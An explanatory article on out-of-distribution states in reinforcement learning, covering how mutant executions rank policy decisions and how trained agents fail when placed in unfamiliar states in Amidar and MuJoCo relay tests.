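# Out-of-distribution states in reinforcement learning policies and how to rank their importance

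## Policies, the states they visit, and what counts as out of distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each situation, or state. A trained policy normally visits only a small part of its environment, so its average score in ordinary test runs is little evidence of what it does elsewhere. The states it visits very rarely or never are its out-of-distribution states. Ranking them by importance means estimating how much the agent's success depends on the action it takes in each one.

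Such states matter because a small disturbance can lead an agent into them. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies in the printer room. It normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor. When the corridor is blocked on a coffee run, the robot goes through the printer room and returns with a photocopy instead of coffee. This fault would not appear while the robot took its usual route.

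### The vocabulary, on a small board

An agent moves across a board of five rows and seven columns, a kind of environment researchers call a gridworld. It starts in the middle square of the leftmost column and has three actions: move right, move right and up, or move right and down. A diagonal move into the top or bottom edge only carries it right. Every action takes it one column further, so a run ends after six moves. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it finishes on the goal, the middle square of the last column, and nothing otherwise. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) used a gridworld with the same three actions to illustrate their ideas in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The version here leaves out their wall and fixes the size, which makes it easy to count squares.

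Such a problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, which *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as a tuple $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, d_0, \gamma)$. On the board, its parts are as follows.

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, the 35 squares.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, the three moves.
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the transition function, the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. On this board it is always 0 or 1. In a game with dice it would often lie in between.
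- $R$ is the reward, 1 for reaching the goal.
- $d_0$ is the distribution of start states, with all its weight on one square.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to contain everything relevant to predicting what happens next. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that the formalism also assumes the agent observes the full state.

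A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An execution, or trajectory, is one run $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$ from a start state to an end state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from there on:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that walks straight along the middle row earns its reward on the sixth move, so the start square has a value of $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

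The visitation distribution records where a policy spends its time. *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (2026) defines it, for runs of fixed length, as an average over time steps:

$$p_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr{}_\pi(s_t = s)$$

If we count all seven positions of a run, the straight-line policy gives each square of the middle row a weight of 1/7 and every other square zero. Many papers instead use a discounted version, $d_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t = s)$, which can give quite different weights. If the agent stays on the goal once it arrives, the same policy with $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the start square a weight of 0.10 and the goal 0.53.

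Both formulas measure the share of time spent in a state, not the chance that a run visits it at all. If an agent opens a door once in every thousand-step run, opening the door takes up only a thousandth of its time, even though it happens in every run. The chance per run is more useful for deciding whether a state is rare.

### Why training narrows the visits

A reinforcement learner's data come from its own behaviour, which changes as it learns, whereas a program that learns to recognise photographs starts from a fixed collection. Suppose the agent on the board begins by choosing among its three actions at random. It will end on the goal in about 21 per cent of runs. It will also wander, passing through the bottom square of the fifth column in about 17 per cent of runs. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely, so successful routes make up more of each new batch of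 training data, until the agent rarely takes any other route.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes how an agent explores at first, then converges on one policy and repeats the same transitions. Some training methods reduce the effect by keeping a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the learner draws. The standard buffer discards its oldest entries first. In one of the paper's set-ups, the share of random actions fell from 100 per cent to zero over the first 20,000 steps. A buffer of 10,000 entries would therefore hold no exploratory experience by step 30,000, while one of 100,000 would keep some until about step 120,000. The difference showed in the paper's tests, where agents with the small buffer got worse at coping with detours from their usual route.

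The objective does little to counter this narrowing. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) observes that to earn the maximum return in a single fixed task, a policy only needs to act optimally in the states that an optimal policy encounters, so learning to act optimally elsewhere would be wasted effort. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) bounds the loss of a policy that is nearly optimal on everything it observed in training and arbitrary on everything else. The loss depends mainly on how much visitation weight falls on the unobserved part. If that weight is close to zero, the policy can behave in any way there and still score almost perfectly.

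### Two meanings of "out of distribution"

"Out of distribution" can mean that a state was absent from the training data or that the finished policy rarely visits it. A state can fit one meaning and not the other, but people often use the two interchangeably.

In Suau's Key2Door environment, for example, an agent in a corridor must fetch a key near one end and then open a door at the other. The state consists of the agent's location and whether it holds the key. Early in training, while the agent is still exploring, it will sometimes reach the door without the key, so the training data contain that state. The finished policy never visits it because it always collects the key first.

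The opposite case arises when states are very fine-grained. In CartPole, a standard exercise, a cart moves left or right to balance a pole on top of it, and four real numbers describe the state. A good policy keeps the pole near vertical, a region that training covered thoroughly, but the exact four numbers at any moment will almost certainly be new.

From here on, a state is "out of distribution" if the trained policy, run without changes, never visits it or visits it with a probability below a small threshold. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (Pouget, Chockler and colleagues, 2020) uses the phrase this way for states "not typically encountered" by the policy. This definition is also practical, because anyone who can run the policy can estimate its visits, whereas the training data are often lost or private. Witty and colleagues raise this difficulty about commercial systems.

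Other authors define "out of distribution" differently. Suau and colleagues use "out-of-trajectory" generalisation for cases where the agent takes an unusual path through the same environment, and contrast it with cases where the environment's rewards, observations or transitions have changed. Mustakim and Lehnert mean a changed distribution of start states. Weltevrede and colleagues count even test states that the agent could never have reached in training as in-distribution, because the training and test tasks come from the same source. A claim that a method "works out of distribution" therefore needs checking against its author's definition.

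### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues divide all valid states by how an agent could come to be in them. They fix a probability $\alpha$ close to zero.

| Kind of state | Definition | On the board, for the straight-line policy |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The policy, run from its usual start states, encounters the state with probability greater than $\alpha$ | The 7 squares of the middle row |
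| Off-policy | Some other policy encounters it with probability greater than $\alpha$, but this one does not | 22 squares above and below the middle row |
| Unreachable | No policy encounters it with probability greater than $\alpha$ | 6 squares, three in each left-hand corner |

The corner squares are unreachable because every move goes right and changes the row by at most one. They are still valid states. An agent placed in the top left corner could get down to the goal, but placing it there would mean altering the environment. An agent can reach off-policy states just by taking different actions. Mutant executions, runs in which a simple default action replaces some of the policy's choices, can therefore reach off-policy states but never unreachable ones. Out-of-distribution states, as defined above, include both off-policy and unreachable states.

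Whether a state counts as on-policy or off-policy depends on $\alpha$. Suppose a slightly random policy enters a certain square in one run out of 200. That square is on-policy at $\alpha = 0.001$ and off-policy at $\alpha = 0.01$, and the board and the policy don't determine which threshold is right.

"On-policy" and "off-policy" more commonly refer to kinds of training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains that on-policy training uses fresh data from the most recent policy for each update, while off-policy training reuses past experience. Murphy's textbook classifies SARSA as on-policy and Q-learning as off-policy. This usage is independent of the one for states, so an agent trained by an off-policy method still has on-policy states, namely the ones its finished policy visits.

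### Frequency, importance and quality

We can't tell how much the decision in a state matters, or how well the policy makes it, from how often the policy visits that state. Every run on the board begins in the start square, yet the first move hardly matters, since a sensible policy can correct any of the three options later. The straight-line policy never visits the bottom square of the fifth column, but the choice there decides the outcome. Two moves remain and the goal is two rows up, so the agent must move diagonally up both times to reach it. The bottom square of the next column is just as far from the policy's usual route, but the agent's choice there makes no difference because it has only one move left and has already lost.

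Witty and colleagues measure quality by how far the value that the policy achieves from a state falls short of the best achievable value, $v^*(s) - v_\pi(s)$. On the bottom square of the fifth column, the best value is 0.9. If the policy goes straight on, as it does everywhere else, it gets nothing, and the shortfall is 0.9. On the hopeless square next to it, the shortfall is zero however badly the policy acts. The shortfall also includes the effect of mistakes that the policy makes later, so a large shortfall does not always mean that the decision in that state was wrong.

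Pouget and colleagues found the same separations in CartPole. The pole is near the centre most of the time, but their method gives high importance scores to states in which the pole is close to falling. They also compared a strong policy, which earned an average reward of 200, with a weak one, which earned 97 after they stopped its training early. The two policies chose the same action about 80 per cent of the time in the tenth of states ranked most important for the strong policy, compared with about 64 per cent over all the states considered. They disagreed often in the tenth of states that came up most frequently. At least in this environment, then, the weak policy's faults lay mostly in lower-ranked states, and a high rank did not indicate a bad decision.

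A state's measured importance also depends on which action the policy's choice is compared with. Pouget and colleagues replace the policy's action with a default one, such as repeating the previous action, and compare the results. On the bottom square of the fifth column, the straight-line policy loses. Repeating the previous action also loses, because the agent can only have arrived there by moving straight or down. The comparison therefore shows no difference and the state looks unimportant, even though a third action would have won.

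### Abstract states

All of this assumes that we can count visits to a state, but in CartPole an exact state practically never occurs twice. Every state would therefore fall below any threshold $\alpha$, including those the policy normally visits. Grouping similar states into one abstract state solves this, because we can then count and score the groups instead.

For CartPole, Pouget and colleagues do this by rounding. The four numbers in a state are the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and the velocity of the pole's tip. Their code rounds the position to a whole number and the two velocities to one decimal place. It divides the angle by 4 and rounds the result to two decimal places, so the angle is rounded in steps of 0.04. Then it drops the minus signs. A state of (0.31, −0.42, 0.05, 0.68) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.01, 0.7), as do many nearby states. For Atari games, where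 the state is an image, they shrink the image to 18 by 14 grey pixels and limit brightness to whole numbers from 0 to 8.

The code drops the signs because CartPole is symmetrical, so a pole leaning left poses the same problem as one leaning right. Pouget and colleagues note that this would fail if the default action were "move right", which helps when the pole leans one way and hurts when it leans the other. But mirroring a state reverses all four signs together, so the symmetry doesn't justify removing each sign separately, as the code does. The code therefore groups (0.31, −0.42, 0.05, −0.68) with the example above, although the pole is falling further in one state and swinging back towards the vertical in the other.

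A group's score combines the scores of its states. In Suau's formula for values, a group's value is the average of its states' values, weighted by each state's share of the group's visits. If 99 in 100 visits are to states where the pole is swinging back, the average barely reflects the state where it is falling. A rare state in a common group can therefore get a score that mostly reflects the group's more frequent states. Finer rounding would separate them but leave fewer visits for scoring each group.

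## How mutant executions reach states the policy rarely visits

The straight-line policy never leaves the middle row of the board, however often it runs. We can see what it does on the other squares only by making the agent take a different action at some point and then letting the policy continue. A mutant execution does this at randomly chosen states. Each set of squares where the default action replaces the policy's choice is a different test, and 35 squares have $2^{35}$ such sets, about 34 billion. Pouget and colleagues avoid trying them all by building the set during the run, so that it includes only states the agent encounters.

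### One run, step by step

1. The run starts with an empty set of mutant states, $S_M$.
2. When the agent enters an abstract state for the first time in the run, a random draw decides how to treat it. With probability $\mu$, the mutation rate, the abstract state joins $S_M$.
3. The agent takes the default action if its abstract state is in $S_M$, and the policy's action if not.
4. If the agent comes back to an abstract state later in the run, the first decision stands and there is no new draw.
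5. When the run ends, the pass condition labels it a pass or a fail.

The next run starts again with an empty set. Let $\phi(s)$ be the abstract state that contains $s$, let $d$ be the default action, and let $h_i$ be the history of the run up to step $i$, meaning the states so far and the actions that led to them. The agent then follows this mutant policy:

$$\pi_{\text{mutant}}(h_i) = \begin{cases} d(h_i) & \text{if } \phi(s_i) \in S_M \\ \pi(s_i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

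The default action can depend on the whole history of the run, whereas the policy looks only at the present state.

Pouget and colleagues describe the procedure with only one set, $S_M$. A program that kept only that set could not distinguish a new state from one it had already left unmutated, and might make a new random draw each time the agent returned to it. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (Levin and Chockler, 2024) gives pseudo-code that avoids this with a second set, $S_N$, for the states in which the agent keeps the policy's action. The program draws only when a state is in neither set. It also keeps both sets for several runs and averages the reward, so it tests each combination of mutant states more than once.

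The rule about returning to a state matters because scoring depends on knowing whether the agent followed the policy or the default in a given state during a given run. If the choice were redrawn on each visit, the agent would usually follow a mixture of the two in a state it visited many times.

The rule can also trap an agent. MiniGrid is a gridworld in which the agent turns or moves forward. Suppose the agent walks up to a wall, where the policy would turn. If that state is a mutant state and the default is to repeat the previous action, the agent walks into the wall and stays where it is. It is still in the same mutant state, so it repeats the move until the run reaches its limit of 322 steps.

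### The five settings

Whoever runs the method has to choose five things. The table gives the choices that Pouget and colleagues made.

| Setting | MiniGrid | CartPole | Atari games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 per game |
| Pass condition | Reward of at least 0.8 | Reward of at least 200 | A reward threshold for each game |
| Default action | Repeat the previous action, or act at random | The same | The same |
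| Mutation rate $\mu$ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Abstraction | None | Rounded numbers | Small grey images |

The paper is inconsistent about two of the Atari settings. Another passage in its appendix gives 500 runs per game. The appendix also lists "reward ≥ 0" as the pass condition for 14 of the games, including Breakout. Since the player never loses points in Breakout, every run would pass under that condition. The main text refers to receiving "more than" a certain reward, which is probably the intended condition.

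The pass condition determines which decisions the method can identify as important. In CartPole, a reward of 200 requires keeping the pole up for the whole run, so a single fall means failure. For a self-driving car, Pouget and colleagues suggest asking whether there was a crash and using "continue driving forwards" as the default. The ranking would then pick out the decisions that most affected whether the car crashed, compared with going straight on. With a reward threshold, decisions that matter only after the agent has passed the threshold will seem unimportant.

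"Repeat the previous action" is $d = a_{i-1}$. It needs a special rule for the first step, when there is no previous action. "Take a random action" is for environments with no obvious simple choice. The agent may then take a different action each time it returns to a mutant state, because the run stores only the decision to act at random there. The default can also be a complete second policy.

None of this involves retraining the policy, so most of the time is spent running it. Computing a ranking took Pouget and colleagues about 10 minutes for CartPole and 21 to 36 minutes for each Atari game.

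### How often a run leaves its usual route

A changed action usually leads to a different next state, and the policy continues from there, so one mutation can put the rest of the run in states that the policy would not have visited by itself. Each new state also gets its own draw, so the agent may move even further from the policy's usual states.

Suppose a run meets $k$ distinct abstract states. Each draw leaves the policy's action in place with probability $1-\mu$, and the draws are independent, so the chance that the run escapes mutation altogether is

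$$(1-\mu)^k$$

If each abstract state is mutated independently with probability $\mu$, a run that visits $k$ distinct abstract states avoids mutation with probability $(1-\mu)^k$. At $\mu = 0.2$, this is about 11 per cent for 10 states and about 1 in 70,000 for 50. Revisiting a state does not increase $k$, so a long run that keeps returning to a few coarse abstract states is more likely to avoid mutation than its number of steps would suggest.

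But a mutation changes nothing if the default action is the same as the policy's. If the two differ with probability $c$ at each new state, the chance of following the usual route throughout is $(1-\mu c)^k$. On the board, a random default differs from "move right" two times in three. At $\mu = 0.2$, about 42 per cent of the straight-line policy's runs would stay in the middle row for all six moves.

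The other default, repeating the previous action, does much worse here. If the first move is to the right, the agent always repeats that move, just as the straight-line policy does, so no mutant execution would leave the middle row at any mutation rate. This default can only lead an agent off its route where the policy would have switched to a different action, such as at a turn in a maze. The random default is therefore better for reaching unfamiliar states beside a long straight stretch.

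### An example with two rows

In a strip of two rows with ten cells each, the policy starts at the left end of the upper row and walks right until it reaches the tenth cell, where the run ends. It makes nine decisions and never enters the lower row. The default action is "right" or "down" with equal chance.

At each cell of the upper row, the agent goes down only if the cell becomes a mutant state and the default is "down". At $\mu = 0.2$, the probability of this is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1$, so the chance of entering the lower row at some point is $1 - 0.9^9$, or 61 per cent. At $\mu = 0.4$, it is $1 - 0.8^9$, or 87 per cent. Most runs therefore include states that the policy never visits.

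The mutation rate also affects where the agent enters the lower row. To go down from the ninth cell, it must first pass through eight cells without going down.

| Mutation rate | Runs that enter the lower row | Runs that go down from the first cell | Runs that go down from the ninth cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | 61% | 10% | 4.3% |
| 0.4 | 87% | 20% | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 99% | 40% | 0.7% |

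Raising the mutation rate above about 0.22 makes the last of these events rarer, because more of the runs have already left the upper row. The agent might still reach the far end of the lower row by walking along it, depending on what the policy does there.

### Compounding error

Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert's decisions, study a similar process, usually to prevent it. The simplest approach, behaviour cloning, trains a program on recordings of the expert to predict the expert's action in each state. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the program's errors can compound because its actions affect which states it sees next.

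Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as follows. A task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. In the states that the expert visits, the copy chooses a different action with average probability $\epsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost of a run, then

$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\epsilon$$

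One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, since the probability of making one during the run is at most $T\epsilon$. The other comes from the steps after that mistake, when the copy may be in states that the recordings never covered and, in the worst case, does badly on every remaining step.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound allows an extra cost of 10, while multiplying the error rate by the number of steps gives only 0.1 mistakes per run. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns from correct sequences to predict each item from the one before, but in use has to rely on its own previous predictions. Their formula for this example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes with the same numbers, so the extra cost can come fairly close to the bound.

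A mutant execution fits this description if we treat the trained policy as the expert and the mutant policy as a deliberately bad copy. In the two-row example at $\mu = 0.2$, the error rate is 0.1 over nine decisions, so the theorem's upper bound on the extra cost is 8.1 out of a possible 9, which would be nearly complete failure.

Whether that happens depends on recovery. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If $\epsilon$ now measures the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits, Ross and colleagues show that

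$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\epsilon$$

If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the task is, and the extra cost grows only linearly in $T$. But $u$ may be as large as $T$ when one wrong action can spoil everything that follows, which makes the bound quadratic again. In a mutant execution, the trained policy has to recover rather than the expert. We don't know $u$ in advance because it depends on how well the policy acts in unfamiliar states.

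Recovery also reduces how many unfamiliar states the runs reach. With the random default and $\mu = 0.2$, mutant executions of the straight-line policy reach the bottom square of the board's fifth column in about 2.1 per cent of runs. Mutant executions of a policy that heads back towards the middle row whenever it is off course reach the same square in only 0.5 per cent of runs, because the policy keeps undoing the earlier changes. A policy that recovers well is therefore harder to test far from its usual route.

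Ross and colleagues use the copy's mistakes to improve its training. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), runs the current copy, records what the expert would do in every state the copy reaches, adds these answers to the training data and trains a new copy. *InfraVLA* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot navigation. When the robot strays too far from a demonstrated path, a supervisor drives it back, and the return becomes training data. Mutant executions need no expert, but they record only what the agent did and whether the run passed, not what the agent should have done.

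Some experimental evidence supports the role of recovery. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that behaviour cloning's performance depended strongly on run length, while DAgger's depended on it less, and suggested recovery as the likely reason.

Later theory has narrowed the claim that the performance gap between a behaviour-cloned policy and its expert grows with the square of the run length. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the growth can be linear if the policy is trained with logarithmic loss. Their result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the copy uses one policy for all time steps, and that the copy can in principle match the expert exactly.

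Mutant executions do not meet the last condition, because the mutation rate keeps the error above zero wherever the default differs from the policy's choice. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when the copy cannot match the expert, may enter states the expert never visits, and cannot consult the expert there. The lower row in the example consists of such states. This growth explains why a modest mutation rate can lead to so many unfamiliar states.

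### States that the runs miss

Mutant executions cannot reach some states at all, such as the board's six corner squares. A poor choice of default action can also keep them from states that are reachable, as "repeat the previous action" does for the straight-line policy.

Other states can be reached, but only very rarely. Suppose the agent can enter a room only if it departs from the policy in five particular states, one after another, and takes the right action each time. If each departure has a probability of 0.1, as in the two-row example, all five happen in 1 run out of 100,000, and a set of 1,000 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of including a visit to the room. The draws are independent, so nothing in the procedure helps the agent complete a detour it has begun.

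Mutant executions can also fail before they reach states late in a run, so states the policy often visits can become rare. If the lower row were a pit, so that going down ended the run, the agent would reach the tenth cell in 39 per cent of runs at $\mu = 0.2$. If the upper row also had 101 cells, the agent would reach the last one in about 1 run out of 38,000, even though the unaltered policy gets there every time. In the Atari experiments, no state beyond the 600th step could appear, because Pouget and colleagues stopped every run there to save time.

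A state that never appears in the runs gets the lowest possible score, so it looks the same in the ranking as a state that was tested and found unimportant. There can be many such states. When Pouget and colleagues later tested simplified policies in the Atari game Boxing, 75 per cent of the states those policies visited had not appeared in the ranking runs.

### Choosing the mutation rate

Pouget and colleagues describe a trade-off similar to the one in the two-row example. If the rate is too high, most runs fail and the agent's behaviour in them is uninteresting. If it is too low, the runs contain too few changes to learn from, and in a large environment the default action will never be tried in many of the states the agent meets. They chose the rates by hand but note that a search program could do it.

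They aimed for a balance of passing and failing runs because the scoring formulas work best with both, but this balance does not guarantee good coverage of rare states. In the ten-cell example with a pit in the lower row, a mutation rate of about 0.15 makes half the runs fail, while a rate of about 0.22 gives the most entries from the ninth cell. If the lower row is harmless and every run passes, no mutation rate will balance the results, and the tester would have to change the pass condition.

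The right rate also depends on how many distinct states a run visits. At $\mu = 0.2$, a run with 10 distinct states has two mutant states on average, and a run with 100 has 20. Keeping the average at two in the second run would require a rate of 0.02. An Atari run of 600 steps could contain as many as 120 mutant states at the rate Pouget and colleagues used. Such a run can still pass if many of the changes make no difference or the policy recovers from them.

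Applying these rates to robots that choose how far or how hard to move would be risky, because MiniGrid, CartPole and the Atari games all have a small set of discrete actions. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitating policy's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run when actions are continuous, even in systems that seem well behaved, but at most polynomially when actions are discrete. A rate that produces a useful mix of passes and failures in a game might make nearly every run of a robot arm fail.

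Levin and Chockler use two mutation rates for each ranking, $\mu$ and $1-\mu$. With 0.2 and 0.8, for example, one set of runs mostly follows the policy and the other mostly takes the default action. They chose this design to find groups of decisions that matter together, but it also widens the range of states the runs reach. The runs at 0.2 are more likely to get far along the policy's usual route before leaving it, and the runs at 0.8 more often reach states that require several mutations in a row.

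## What policies do when they are placed in unfamiliar states

Mutant executions take a policy into states it would not normally reach, and their outcome depends on how well it acts there. Several research groups have tested this by placing trained agents in such states, letting them continue on their own, and measuring their performance. Agents that almost never failed in ordinary runs often failed most of the time in these tests, although they failed much less often on some tasks than on others.

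### An agent that stops moving

Witty and colleagues ran their tests on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it crosses each of 88 line segments. The game ends when the player touches one of five enemies. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Amidar always starts from the same position and has no randomness, so an agent can score well by learning one good route and repeating it.

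To produce off-policy states, which the agent could reach but normally doesn't, they used three methods:

- Random actions: the agent plays normally for between 100 and 900 steps, takes 10 or 20 random actions in a row, and then goes back to its policy.
- Human starts: four people played 30 games each. The researchers picked 75 long recordings and let the agent take over at nine points in each.
- Agent swaps: the agent takes over midway through a game played by a differently trained agent.

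A block of random actions resembles a mutant execution, except that a mutant execution scatters its changes through the run. Blocks are better at producing detours that take several steps. For example, the room that an agent can enter only by leaving its route in five states in a row is reached in 1 mutant execution out of 100,000. An agent that takes five random actions, with two to choose from each time, enters it in 1 run out of 32, but only if the block begins in the right state. The player may also die before the block ends, and Witty and colleagues warn testers to check for this.

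To test agents in unreachable states, Witty and colleagues wrote Intervenidar, a copy of the game Amidar whose internal settings a tester can edit. They made five kinds of change before play began. A changed game might be harder, so they also trained a new agent on each version to see what score was possible.

| Change to the game | Score of an agent trained on the changed game, compared with the normal score |
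|---|---|
| One extra vertical line segment | 94% |
| Player starts on a random free tile | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled in | 77% |
| One enemy moved up to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

They measured the total reward the agent collected from the new state onwards and the value-estimate error, $\hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$, which is the network's prediction of future reward minus what the policy actually earns. For instance, the straight-line policy earns nothing from the bottom square of the board's fifth column, so if its network predicted 0.9, the best value available there, the error would be 0.9. The value-estimate error is useful in states where every policy earns zero, because it still shows whether the network predicts that zero correctly.

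The agent did worst when some segments were already filled in or when the player started somewhere new. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had crossed a single segment. In one example, filling in one segment cut the reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. The table shows that agents can do well in both versions, so difficulty doesn't explain the poor results. The result for missing enemies is harder to interpret, because even the agent trained on that version managed only 14 per cent of the normal score, although it had fewer things to avoid.

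From the normal start, the network's predictions were about right, with small errors in both directions. In off-policy and unreachable states, they were always too high on average. The overestimates were largest in the conditions where the agent earned the lowest rewards, so anyone relying on the predictions would have had the least warning there.

Games also ended sooner, and predictions were less accurate, in unreachable states than in off-policy ones. Mutant executions can produce only off-policy states, so they could not have found the most dramatic Amidar failures. These results also come from only one game, which is unusually easy to memorise.

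### Taking over from another agent

Failing from a state is only a fault if success was possible. Random actions can leave an agent in a position that no policy could rescue, like the hopeless square in the board's sixth column. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, get round this by taking their test states from successful runs by other agents. They call a state controllable if it occurs at some step $t$ of a run that earns a high total reward, with at least $L$ steps still to go:

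$$t \le T - L$$

Here $T$ is the length of the run. The successful run shows that at least one agent could carry on from there.

Lan and colleagues' method, relay evaluation, has one agent start a run and another take over partway through. They used four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: Humanoid, which has two legs, arms and a torso; Walker2d, a flat two-legged figure; Hopper, which has one leg; and Ant, which has four. They trained 10 agents with each of four algorithms on each robot, 160 in all. Three of the algorithms were standard: Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The fourth was a version of PPO designed to withstand tampering with the agent's observations.

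Each agent made 200 runs. The researchers kept the 100 with the highest rewards and sampled five states from each, which gave 500 states for every other agent to start from. An agent failed if the simulator stopped the run before $L$ more steps had passed, typically because the robot had fallen over.

The table shows how often agents failed when they took over from other agents trained with the same algorithm and differing only in random seed. The last column gives the range of failure rates for agents that continued from their own states.

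| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Hardened PPO | Own states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% | 77.0% | 0.1–3.9% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% | 76.2% | 0–0.8% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% | 39.5% | 0–0.9% |
| Ant | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 0.6–1.3% |

The Humanoid PPO agents were the most striking case, failing from 81.6 per cent of the states that other PPO agents had produced, whereas the agents that produced those states failed from only 3.9 per cent. Failure rates also varied widely between agents. For SAC on Humanoid, the average was 38.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 33.9 percentage points. These agents' ordinary failure rates were all close to zero, so those rates would not have shown which agents would cope better with the handover.

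When Lan and colleagues watched the robots to find out why, they saw that each agent balanced by holding the upper body in a particular posture, and that this posture differed between agents. An agent that takes over has to move the robot from the other agent's posture to its own without falling, and it had little practice at this in training. The four-legged Ant is hard to tip over, so a clumsy handover does little harm. In the terms used for compounding error, the loss $u$ from a single wrong action is small for Ant, but for Humanoid it may be all the reward left in the run.

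When Lan and colleagues plotted states from six Humanoid agents in two dimensions, each agent's states formed a separate cluster. This suggests that the states are out of distribution for the agent that takes over, but plots of this type can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the failure rates are probably better evidence.

The hardened PPO agents did no better than ordinary PPO agents on Walker2d. They had been trained to handle small errors in their observations, and being placed in another agent's posture is a much larger change. A policy can therefore be robust to small observation errors but still fragile in unfamiliar states.

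The SAC agents' value estimates gave some warning of failure. In Humanoid, the estimates averaged 590 on the agents' own states. On states from other SAC agents, they averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it fell, though the two groups overlapped a good deal. In Hopper, the latter two averages were 355 and 337, too close to be much use for telling success from failure.

An agent's value estimates in unfamiliar states can apparently be either too high or too low. Witty and colleagues compared each estimate in Amidar with the reward the agent then earned, and the estimates were always too high. Lan and colleagues compared estimates between states, so the drop they found doesn't necessarily contradict the Amidar result, because an estimate can fall in an unfamiliar state and still be too high. But in the Humanoid states where the agents succeeded, the estimates were probably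 too low. The agents earned about 5.5 points per step after taking over, close to the 5.65 they averaged in ordinary runs, yet their estimates were only about half the usual figure.

### Training from more starting points

If agents fail because they have practised on too few states, starting some of their training runs from other states should help. Lan and colleagues first used starting states produced by other, fully trained SAC agents. When these came from one such agent, the Humanoid failure rate on states from unfamiliar SAC agents rose from 38.0 to 55.7 per cent. Lan and colleagues suggest that the learner adapted too closely to that agent's runs. With eight agents the rate fell to 11.4 per cent, and using 16 brought no further improvement. This approach takes a lot of extra training because the other agents have to be trained first.

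Their second method, self-trajectory augmentation, needs no other agents. It uses states from the learner's own earlier runs.

1. Before each training run, the program decides at random whether to use the normal starting position or a stored state.
2. If it uses a stored state, it draws a few candidates that once led to high rewards and picks the one to which the agent now gives the lowest value estimate.
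3. The agent plays from that state for a short time, since failures usually come soon after a takeover.
4. The program then stores any new states that were followed by high rewards over the next 50 steps.

The second step looks for states the agent used to handle well and has since become unsure of. On Humanoid, the failure rate after taking over from SAC agents fell from 38.0 to 5.8 per cent. On states from hardened PPO agents, which had been the hardest, it fell from 83.8 to 25.2 per cent. Walker2d and Hopper agents failed about a third as often as before when they took over from SAC agents. These improvements did not lower the agents' ordinary scores or require more training steps. The choice of state also mattered, since the Humanoid failure rate on SAC states was 19.7 per cent, rather than 5.8, when the program picked stored states without using the value estimates.

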